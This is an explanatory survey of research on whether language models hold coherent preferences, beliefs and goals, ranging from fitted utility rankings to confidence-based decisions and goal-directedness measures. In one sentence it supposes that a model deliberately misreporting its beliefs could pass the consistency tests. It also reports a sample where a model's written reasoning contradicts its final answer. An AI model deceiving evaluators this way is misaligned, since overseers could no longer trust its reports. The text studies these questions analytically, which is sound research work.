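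Continuity lets an observer measure *u*. Suppose an agent can have $20 for certain or a lottery that pays $30 with probability *p* and $10 otherwise. If we set *u*($10) = 0 and *u*($30) = 1, and the agent is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, then *u*($20) = 0.7. An agent that cares only about the average payout would be indifferent at *p* = 0.5. Both agents are rational, since the axioms put no limits on taste. Independence means that a component shared by two options can't affect the choice between them. If one option is a 67% chance of $30 and the other a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 the rest of the time, then 0.33 × *u*($10) appears in both expected utilities and cancels.

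A preference cycle breaks transitivity. One set of questions in *Sparks of Rationality* compares a lie that saves someone's life, a truth that results in a death, and a silence that results in a death. Suppose a model judges the lie better than the truth, the truth better than the silence, and the silence better than the lie. A utility function would then need

*u*(lie) > *u*(truth) > *u*(silence) > *u*(lie)

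and no number is greater than itself. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples like this one, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

### From exam questions to a fitted ranking

*Rationality Report Cards* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of economic rationality in language models. It introduced the benchmark later known as STEER, which divides rationality into 64 elements, ranging from arithmetic to choosing on behalf of a group. Of the 14 models tested, those with fewer than 40 billion parameters could not reliably beat random guessing, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, did no better than guessing on the hardest questions. Scoring requires a correct answer to each question, so where the axioms allow several, Raman and colleagues picked one. By default, they assumed an agent that cares only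 about average payouts, but users of the benchmark can choose to reward caution instead.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested models on choices with no predefined correct answers. They wrote 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and Japanese citizenship for a selection of AIs. In each prompt, they described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually repeated each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and presented each pair in both orders. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them. Their software favored pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

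Because a model's answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a random utility model of a type named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome a mean utility *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, and treats every answer as though the language model drew a utility at random for each outcome and picked the higher one. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is then

*P(x ≻ y)* = Φ( (*μₓ* – *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²) )

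where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

Suppose the fit gives "You receive a horse" a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the kayak a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability that the model picks the horse is Φ(0.8), or 79%, which is about 16 times in 20. If $500,000 has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the formula predicts that the model will pick the money over the kayak 98% of the time, even if it has never been asked to choose between them. Predictions for pairs left out of the fitting are the real test of whether one utility function describes the model. The accuracy score is lenient, however, because it depends only on which outcome the model picks more often, so a horse picked 55% of the time counts the same as one picked 95% of the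 time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, far below the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The accuracy of the fitted utilities rose steadily with model size. Larger models also had clearer preferences between outcomes, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness, but this sign is imperfect because the completeness axiom allows indifference. A model indifferent between all 500 outcomes would satisfy all four axioms, with the same utility for every outcome.

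The researchers also trained linear formulas to predict the fitted utilities from a network's internal activity, and in larger models these did nearly as well as the direct fit. The network therefore contains the information needed to rank the outcomes. Testing whether it uses that information to choose would require changing the activity and seeing whether the choices change.

### Lotteries and open questions

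Transitive choices between guaranteed outcomes give only a ranking. To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the comparisons. If the fit gives $100 a utility of 0.6 and $0 a utility of –1, an even chance of either should get –0.2. The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the expected utility of its outcomes shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for uncertain events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly equal to the average over the individual candidates.

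Another experiment used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points that led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. If one starting point leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that cares only about endings should value the starting points at 0.7 and 0.2, on a scale where the bad ending is 0 and the good ending is 1. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made a promotion less likely, so the test does not guarantee a good fit.

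Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This supports the claim that the ranking extends beyond the A-or-B format, but the models were still only stating preferences, and their answers had no real consequences.

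### The prompt and the training behind a ranking

A fitted utility function describes a model under a particular prompt. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model that it was a given politician, asked it the same kinds of question, and fitted a utility function to the answers. The fitted utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce very different rankings. We would expect this from the persona accounts of Shanahan, Marks and their colleagues, since a network that imitates a fairly consistent person will make fairly consistent choices. *Utility Engineering* suggests that larger models have similar rankings because they share pretraining data.

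Training can also change the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, with a language model playing people drawn from US census data, and trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reproduce the assembly's votes. The trained model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, the share of its answers that matched the option with its highest fitted utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

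The three measures from the opening section are distinct in this experiment. The training objective was mainly to match the model's probability of answering "A" to the assembly's share of votes. The fitted utility was the ranking that the researchers later inferred from the model's choices. The experiment did not measure a task score, such as whether the model can repair a login page. All the evidence for a utility function in these studies concerns the fitted utility, which can be coherent even in a model that performs its tasks badly.

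### Reasoning models and the axioms

Tak and colleagues tested the axioms one at a time and allowed a third answer, "Indifferent". For completeness, a model had to give the same answer when the researchers swapped the order of the options. For transitivity, it had to avoid cycles within triples such as the one about lying. For continuity, the researchers offered a choice between a certain $20 and a lottery that paid $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the certain $20 to the lottery and never switched back. For independence, they checked whether adding the same lottery to both options reversed the model's choice.

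Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered directly, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without such reasoning often fail basic requirements, so economists should not use them as rational agents at all.

In two of the four tests, continuity and independence, the prompt told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model that obeys and can multiply will pass both, so these scores measure how well it pursues an assigned goal, which is closer to a task score than to a fitted utility. The later experiments set no such goal, but Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, still chose almost exactly by average payout, taking a gamble when the average exceeded the certain sum and refusing when it didn't.

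A model's answer does not always follow from its written reasoning. In one published sample, Qwen3-8B has to choose between receiving $20 and receiving $30. It writes that it is an AI and can't receive money, speculates about what the user is testing, and concludes that it should respond "Indifferent". It then picks the $30. The tests score only the final answers, so a model can pass them even when its reasoning supports a different answer.

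Several departures from rational choice remained even with reasoning. People usually demand more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it. Qwen3-4B instead stated lower selling prices than buying prices. This is worse than the human habit, because a trader who bought a mug from the model for $8 and sold it back for $10 would gain $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may have taught the models to set generous prices. Qwen3-4B also asked for a smaller premium to wait for money as the delay grew, whereas Qwen3-8B mostly asked for a larger one, as one would expect.

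Prompts about emotion also changed the fitted preferences. When told to act as though afraid, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled at any of the odds tested, and its compliance with the axioms fell modestly. A frightened investor can be rational with a different utility function, so the refusal to gamble isn't itself a mistake. But a utility function fitted to the model's choices without the prompt will predict its choices with the prompt very poorly.

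### Order, wording and the missing neutral option

When a model has to choose between two outcomes, their order can decide its answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that in pairs where models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B", whichever outcome had that label. They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. If it always answers "A", each outcome wins in one order and loses in the other, so averaging the two orders gives each outcome 50%. Across many models, a utility function fit the answers much better after this averaging.

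The better fit only weakly supports this reply, because averaging removes a bias toward a letter whatever its cause. The car example is stronger support. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between a car and $3,000. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, so the letter mattered only in between. Its answers at these three amounts fit indifference, but they also fit a gap in the ranking. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $3,500. If it were indifferent between the car and each sum, transitivity would make it indifferent between $3,000 and $3,500, which is hard to believe. It would be more natural to say that GPT-4o has no settled way to compare cars with money in that range, in which case completeness would fail.

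In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenge the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons.

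The neutral answers fit a utility function that gives every country the same value, and the forced answers fit one that ranks the countries. The same model therefore has two utility functions for the same outcomes, depending on whether the scale allows a neutral answer. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the format of the question. One possible reply draws on *Utility Engineering*, which notes that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country when asked directly. On this view, post-training taught the model to give the neutral answer, and forced choices reveal preferences that the neutral answer hides.

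A model could produce both results if it regards the lives as equal and breaks the tie with some weak association when it has to choose. That would explain a ranking, but not the claim that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this rate from fitted curves of the form *U(N)* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives. If *a* is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one means the curves are 2.3*a* apart, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and, as they acknowledge, did not recompute these rates. A better test would offer GPT-4o ten lives in one country, one life in another, and a neutral option. If the nationality effect is only a tie-breaker, GPT-4o should choose the ten lives.

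The two papers mostly measure different things, so their findings on wording conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options, and put long software bug reports before the questions. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the rankings from these variations correlated highly with one another. Khan and colleagues asked five models survey questions and found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of text, often moved the responses by more than the typical difference between countries' populations. They also had the models compare versions of the same job application letter rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach clearly affected the results on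 three of the six cultural dimensions.

A correlation over a broad list of outcomes can stay high while many close comparisons, such as between two versions of one letter, flip, because large differences, such as between an asteroid impact and a kayak, dominate it. The evidence is consistent with models that have a stable coarse ranking but whose ranking of similar outcomes depends on the question. Khan and colleagues allow that stable preferences may exist in narrow cases and don't regard such surveys as fundamentally invalid.

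### From answers to work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, began by repeating the fitting with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and a set of government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case. This confirms that forced choices also yield a coherent ranking in models newer than those of 2024, though it doesn't address the neutral option.

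The same study also tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese as entries in a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models, which did not see the promise, compared pairs of entries, one written for a top-third outcome and one for a bottom-third outcome. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

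The models had room to improve. Adding an explicit appeal to work hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better entry 61.2% of the time. The consequences described in the prompt also affected the entries. When winning would fund something harmful, of a kind that developers probably train models to oppose, the entry beat one with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed refusals.

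An agent with a real utility function could still work equally hard for two outcomes it values differently. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.25 and lowers utility by 1 unit. If the outcomes are worth 10 and 6 units, the effort gains 2.5 or 1.5 units, which is more than the 1 unit lost in both cases. Most of the outcomes were lives saved, so even the low-ranked ones may have been worth the effort. But such an agent should have done better work for a preferred outcome than for no outcome, and Zhou and Ackerman report that the models didn't. A model might also have doubted that any sponsor existed, and so expected to gain nothing from effort. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which is some evidence against this explanation, although training to avoid harmful requests could produce the same drop even if the models didn't believe in the sponsor.

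The gap may be narrower for actions that resemble the original questions. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues from the same year in which models' preferences predicted their advice on charitable donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advising someone where to donate is a choice between outcomes, whereas writing an essay or repairing auth.ts involves thousands of smaller choices, none of them between the outcomes in the fitted ranking.

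## Experiments on whether a model's decisions follow its stated probabilities

The outcome of an agent's action usually depends partly on facts the agent may not know, such as where a bug is or whether a patient is ill. To compare the expected utilities of its actions, the agent therefore needs beliefs about these facts as well as preferences over outcomes.

An observer who sees only a model's choice can't tell whether its beliefs or its preferences explain it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions. The assistant may be too confident in its diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the user, and a developer would need a different remedy in each case. Researchers therefore ask a model for a probability as well as a decision and check whether the decision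 is consistent with the probability.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability *p*, and a doctor has to decide whether to order a test. Testing a healthy patient (a false positive) costs *C*_FP, failing to test a sick one (a false negative) costs *C*_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of testing is (1 – *p*)*C*_FP, and the expected cost of not testing is *p* *C*_FN. Testing is better when *p* *C*_FN > (1 – *p*)*C*_FP, which rearranges to

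*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

If a false positive has a loss of 1 and a false negative has a loss of 2, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. At *p* = 0.4, the expected loss is 0.6 from testing and 0.8 from not testing, so the doctor should test. At *p* = 0.3, the expected losses are 0.7 and 0.6, so the doctor should not test.

The probability threshold for ordering a test depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. A doctor who considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless test has a threshold of 10%, so she will order the test if she puts the probability of disease at 20%. A doctor who considers a missed case only twice as bad will also order the test if he puts the probability at 50%.

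### Answering when mistakes are expensive

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the threshold by letting models answer a question or abstain. The prompt told the models that they would score 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and –*λ* for a wrong answer, with penalties as high as 100. Wrongly answering loses *λ* points and wrongly abstaining forgoes 1 point, so a model should answer when its confidence exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*). At *λ* = 10 the threshold is 91%. A model that is 70% confident would expect 0.7 – 0.3 × 10 = –2.3 points from answering and should abstain.

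The models almost never did, whatever the penalty. Wang and colleagues compared ten models' decisions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with the decisions their stated confidence called for. At penalties of 10 or more, the two agreed between 12% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The researchers then had software apply the threshold to the stated confidence and overrule the model. This improved every model's score, and GPT-5-mini's rose from –0.54 to –0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

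All ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining every time. The stated confidence must have been too high as well. On this exam, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 47 percentage points for every model, although Wang and colleagues describe such confidence as often well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right.

A model could also have a strong preference for answering, perhaps because its training rewarded correct answers and did not penalize wrong ones. At *λ* = 0, the threshold is zero and always answering is optimal. Such a model might be maximizing something, but not the score described in the prompt.

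### Accepting and declining contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, judge models' decisions more favourably and their confidence similarly. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each to write a Python function, that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result before seeing the next offer. The researchers drew the tasks equally from those that every tested model had solved and those that none had, with small adjustments for two newer models. On average, a model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing, and one that accepted only those it could complete would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

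At each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for the cutoff in stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cutoffs reproduced nearly all the decisions of every model. A rational agent is indifferent at its cutoff, so from a cutoff of *p* at profit *w* the researchers could work out the utility of money:

*p u*(*w* + 1) + (1 – *p*) *u*(*w* – 1) = *u*(*w*)

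Suppose a model with no profit so far has a cutoff of 60%. Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 gives *u*(–1) = –1.5, so losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this way. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions are approximately rational given the models' own estimates.

The researchers report that every fitted utility function rises with profit, as it should for a rational agent, but this does not support the conclusion because the equation guarantees it. The equation can be rewritten as *p*[*u*(*w* + 1) – *u*(*w*)] = (1 – *p*)[*u*(*w*) – *u*(*w* – 1)], so any cutoffs strictly between 0 and 100% will give a rising function. The evidence for the conclusion is how well the cutoffs fit the decisions, but if a model accepts nearly everything, a very low cutoff will fit. The models also wrote the probability and the decision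 on the same line, so they could have based the decision on the number they had just written.

The results of the contract experiment and the abstention test are compatible because the contract experiment never varied the stakes. A model that acts whenever its confidence exceeds 60%, regardless of the penalty, would look rational in the contract experiment and fail the abstention test.

The estimates were poor. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50% even after it had seen its own failures. Suppose a model states an 80% chance of success on contracts that it completes half the time. It expects to earn 0.8 – 0.2 = $0.60 per contract but earns nothing on average. Accepting is the right decision given the estimate. But Russell and Norvig's definition of rationality also takes into account the record of earlier failures, so an agent that doesn't learn from that record is not fully rational,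 even if its decisions follow perfectly from its estimates.

Some models did learn to be more cautious. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the offers and its profit had risen, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve. A model can raise its profit just by being more selective. For example, it might state a 90% chance of success on tasks it can solve and 70% on tasks it can't. With a cutoff of 60%, it would accept every task and earn nothing, but with a cutoff of 80%, it would accept only the tasks it can solve and earn the maximum. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero.

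### Testing stated probabilities without knowing the utilities

Yamin and colleagues gave models descriptions of patients. They asked in one conversation for the probability of a condition, and in another for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They don't assume that a model adopts any particular payoffs. Two of the four tasks used real records on heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used probability models, built by a medical expert, of fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

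The researchers asked whether any near-rational agent could make these decisions if the stated probabilities were its beliefs. A near-rational agent maximizes expected utility minus a penalty that depends on its choice probabilities, as in the KL-penalized objective from reinforcement learning, so its choices may be random. The agent's utility may depend on its action and the patient's true condition, but not directly on the description of the patient. Without this restriction, a utility function could reward whatever the model did in each case, as the measure *M_f* does for any deterministic agent.

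If an agent's decisions follow its stated probabilities, those probabilities must be sufficient, meaning that once the probability is known, the decision gives no further information about the patient's condition. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 20 patients, 10 of whom are sick, and rules it out in the other 80, 20 of whom are sick. The disease rate is 50% in the first group and 25% in the second, so the decisions used information that the stated probability did not include.

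The agent's choices also have to be monotonic in the stated probability. As the probability of illness rises, the choices should shift toward actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues sorted the probabilities into five bins and searched for any utilities under which the choices shift this way from each bin to the next.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To gauge the size of the failure, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the true condition from the stated probability, then added the decision as an input and measured how much the squared error fell. They also checked how the probabilities changed when they told the language models in the prompt that squared error would determine the score, a rule that rewards honest reporting.

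| Model | Average fall in error after adding the decision | Tasks with clearly monotonic choices | Typical variation between repeated answers | Typical change under the scoring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

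Llama 4 Scout did worst overall and was the only model to violate monotonicity outright, though only slightly, on the fever task. Six of the remaining results, including all four for diabetes, were too close to zero to show a clear rise. The average fall in error was indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek R1.

A failure of sufficiency could result from noise in the reported number rather than from the model withholding information. Suppose a model decides on the basis of a 30% belief but, when asked in a separate conversation, gives any figure from 20% to 40%. The decision then carries information that the report lacks, even though both come from the same belief. This explanation is plausible because repeated answers typically vary by about ten percentage points.

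Yamin and colleagues prove that if sufficiency and monotonicity both hold, some near-rational agent with the stated belief would produce the same data. This doesn't prove that the model itself holds that belief. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could pass both tests if it was skilful enough.

A model's stated probabilities can also fit its decisions without obeying the laws of probability. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of diabetes at 10% if the patient exercises and 20% if not, and puts the chance that the patient exercises at 30%. It should then put the overall chance of diabetes at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. In checks of this kind, the language models were usually much less consistent than a conventional statistical model, and those that did well on the decision tests were not reliably more consistent than the others.

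### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) deal with noise by asking a model many questions about the same case and inferring a single belief from its answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and decided whether to vote against a given player. In the third, it forecast which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

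Each model gave 16 answers per case. Three were assessments of probability: a number, a range and a verbal rating such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, and the prompts for 12 of these gave a decision rule in one of three ways. For kidney disease, the prompt might instruct the model to screen anyone with at least a 33.3% chance of having it, state that a missed case is twice as bad as needless screening, or offer a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. All three imply a threshold of one third for an agent that maximizes the average payoff. Ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, instead of 2 to 1, gave thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

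The statistical model assigns each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which Smolin and Wilder interpret as the language model's degree of belief. In the version that covers all three ways of stating the rule, the odds of saying yes are

odds(yes) = *e*^*α* × (odds(*z*) / odds(*τ*))^*β*

where *τ* is the threshold in the prompt, the odds of a probability *x* are *x*/(1 – *x*), and *α* and *β* come from the data. With *α* = 0, the model says yes half the time when *z* equals the threshold. Suppose *τ* is one third, so its odds are 0.5, and *z* is 0.5, so its odds are 1. The ratio is 2. If *β* = 2, the odds of a yes are 4 to 1, or 80%, and if *β* = 5, they are 32 to 1, or 97%. A large *β* therefore describes a model that applies a nearly sharp cutoff.

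The researchers fitted these relationships on some cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and predicted the rest. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Random guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, the concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

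Smolin and Wilder also tested predictions on unfamiliar prompts. They fitted the relationships on two ways of stating the rule and tested them on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then changed both at once. Predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. Accurate prediction on unfamiliar prompts is stronger evidence than on familiar ones, because the observer has no examples of how the model behaves in the new setting and has to rely on the meaning of the threshold.

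Less capable models could rank the cases correctly by probability and still not make the decision they were instructed to make. The researchers compared the probability cutoffs implied by the models' answers with those in the prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following instructions. Weaker models used different cutoffs for equivalent prompts, and often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet. A person who dislikes risk might do the same, so the higher cutoff for bets isn't necessarily irrational. But if a weak model states a probability of 40%, a developer can't safely assume that it will accept a bet with a threshold of one third.

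For the best models, a single stated probability preserved over 90% of the predictive success that all the other answers provided. The decisions of highly capable models also added little information about the truth beyond the *z* that Smolin and Wilder inferred from all 16 answers. These results support noise as an explanation for much of the failure Yamin and colleagues found, although the two studies used different models and measures.

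In the kidney-disease prompts, a higher probability always favours the "yes" option, so some of the agreement between answers could come from a readiness to say yes about patients who sound ill. GPT-5.6 Terra's cutoffs follow the instructions, which makes it less likely that this readiness explains all the agreement. A bet that paid out when the patient was healthy would test this directly. All the thresholds were at or below one third, whereas the abstention experiment used thresholds of 91% and higher. A model that responds well to instructions to act on weak evidence may still fail to hold back when it needs to be nearly certain.

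### Whether a belief belongs to the model or to one run

The same model can reach different conclusions about the same case in two conversations, because it samples its reasoning. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five passages of reasoning about each case, without stating a probability. They then restarted the model five times from the end of each passage and asked for a probability each time. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 750 probabilities per model and domain.

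The choice of passage typically accounted for about half the variation in the probabilities for a given case. If the belief belonged entirely to the weights, answers from the same passage would be no more alike than answers from different passages. Suppose continuations of one passage average 30% and continuations of another passage about the same patient average 50%. An observer who knows only which model is running will miss that difference.

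The model's beliefs still depend partly on its weights. In a larger version of the experiment, the researchers inferred a belief from answers that followed one passage and used it to predict answers that followed another. The predictions were usually still useful, but they were better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers followed the same passage. Two runs of a coding agent may therefore start with similar expectations about a bug and diverge once they have reasoned about it, so an observer who wants to predict a run's next edit should question that run rather than another.

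### Simple decisions with payoffs in the prompt

These experiments simplify the problem a working agent faces. Each unknown has only two values (the patient is ill or healthy, or the answer is right or wrong), so one probability is enough to describe it. An agent looking for a bug may need a probability for each of 30 files. The screening task also ends with a single decision, whereas a coding agent that runs a test has to consider what it will do after each possible result. Smolin and Wilder name tasks beyond single decisions as an important next step.

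The prompt also supplied the payoffs in the abstention experiment, the contracts and most of the decisions in the 16-answer study. A model that uses a threshold of one third when the prompt says that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm has followed the instruction, but the result doesn't show how it would weigh the two errors without being told. Yamin and colleagues avoid specifying a utility function, but their method can show only that a suitable one exists, and many may fit.

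Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on a task with several steps. The model had to find its way through a maze drawn in text, collect a key and open a door. They estimated its beliefs about its position from the network's internal activity rather than from its stated beliefs, and inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the estimated beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.47 when the model had to move at once to 0.27 after it had reasoned, even though the estimated beliefs became less certain.

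These figures depend on a rough estimate of the model's values. After the model reasoned, the inferred values predicted only 45% of its moves in new cases, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. Some of the apparent gap between belief and action may therefore come from error in the estimated values. Three published examples are clearer evidence of a gap. In each, the model chose a direction even though it correctly reported in a separate query that a wall blocked that direction.

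### Is successful prediction enough for belief?

Interpretationism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, associate the view with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett and note that not all philosophers accept it. If interpretationism is correct, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence about whether language models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder don't commit themselves to interpretationism, and they accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

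The usual objection to interpretationism is that the right behaviour can come from the wrong mechanism. A table like the one in Russell and Norvig's table-driven agent could, in principle, list a sensible answer to every possible question about every patient. An observer could predict the answers by attributing beliefs to the table, but many people would say it has none. An interpretationist can accept that the table has beliefs, or can require something of the mechanism as well as the behaviour, which gives up part of the view. No language model could store such a table, so its success on new cases must come from something more general, though that need not resemble human belief.

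Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both a system's internal representations and its dispositions to act. They survey several theories of what makes an internal state represent something, such as carrying information about it or being caused by it in the right way, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each theory. If a belief requires an internal representation, predicting a model's answers gives only incomplete evidence that it has the belief, and studies of the network's activity matter more.

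Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain kinds of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If they are right, a model's output of "30%" is not literally a claim about the patient. An interpretationist would reply that a model has intentions if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well enough, so the two sides disagree about what an intention is. The statistical results hold on either view, because a doctor can use the number to predict the model's decision without knowing whether the number means anything.

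Interpretationism attributes beliefs and desires together, because neither predicts an action without the other. In most of these experiments, the prompt supplied something in place of the desires, and the predictions worked well for capable models. But in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models' own fitted preferences made no detectable difference to their work. An interpretationist therefore currently has better grounds for attributing beliefs to language models than for attributing lasting desires.

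## Experiments on whether behaviour and errors over long tasks follow one goal

If a model has a lasting desire, that desire should show in long tasks, where an agent has to work toward the same result through many small choices. Some researchers assign a model a goal in the prompt and measure how much of its ability the model uses to pursue that goal. Other experiments test whether a model that misses its assigned goal fails in the same way every time.

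### Separating ability from the use of ability

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from a set of blocks, and it picks the wrong blocks. It may be bad at measuring them, or it may not have measured them enough. The task score is the same in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tell the two apart by testing each ability separately first. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

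GD = (*R* – *R*₀) / (*R*\* – *R*₀)

where *R* is the agent's average score, *R*₀ is the average score from choosing actions at random, and *R*\* is the best average score that any policy with the agent's abilities could earn. A result of 1 means that the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. An agent that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

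Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm tall. The tallest two-block tower is 17 cm, and a random pair averages 15.3 cm. If the agent measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but the towers it builds average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 – 15.3)/(16.8 – 15.3) = 0.6.

Nobody can observe *R*\* directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They ask the model to measure one block as accurately as it can, and they record its errors. The simulation then adds errors drawn from these to the true heights of all the blocks, picks the two that now look tallest, and records their true heights. The estimate is the average over 10,000 repetitions. The estimates for the other tasks are made similarly, but with more abilities to test.

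| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers move by move | The previous three, plus building a given arrangement |
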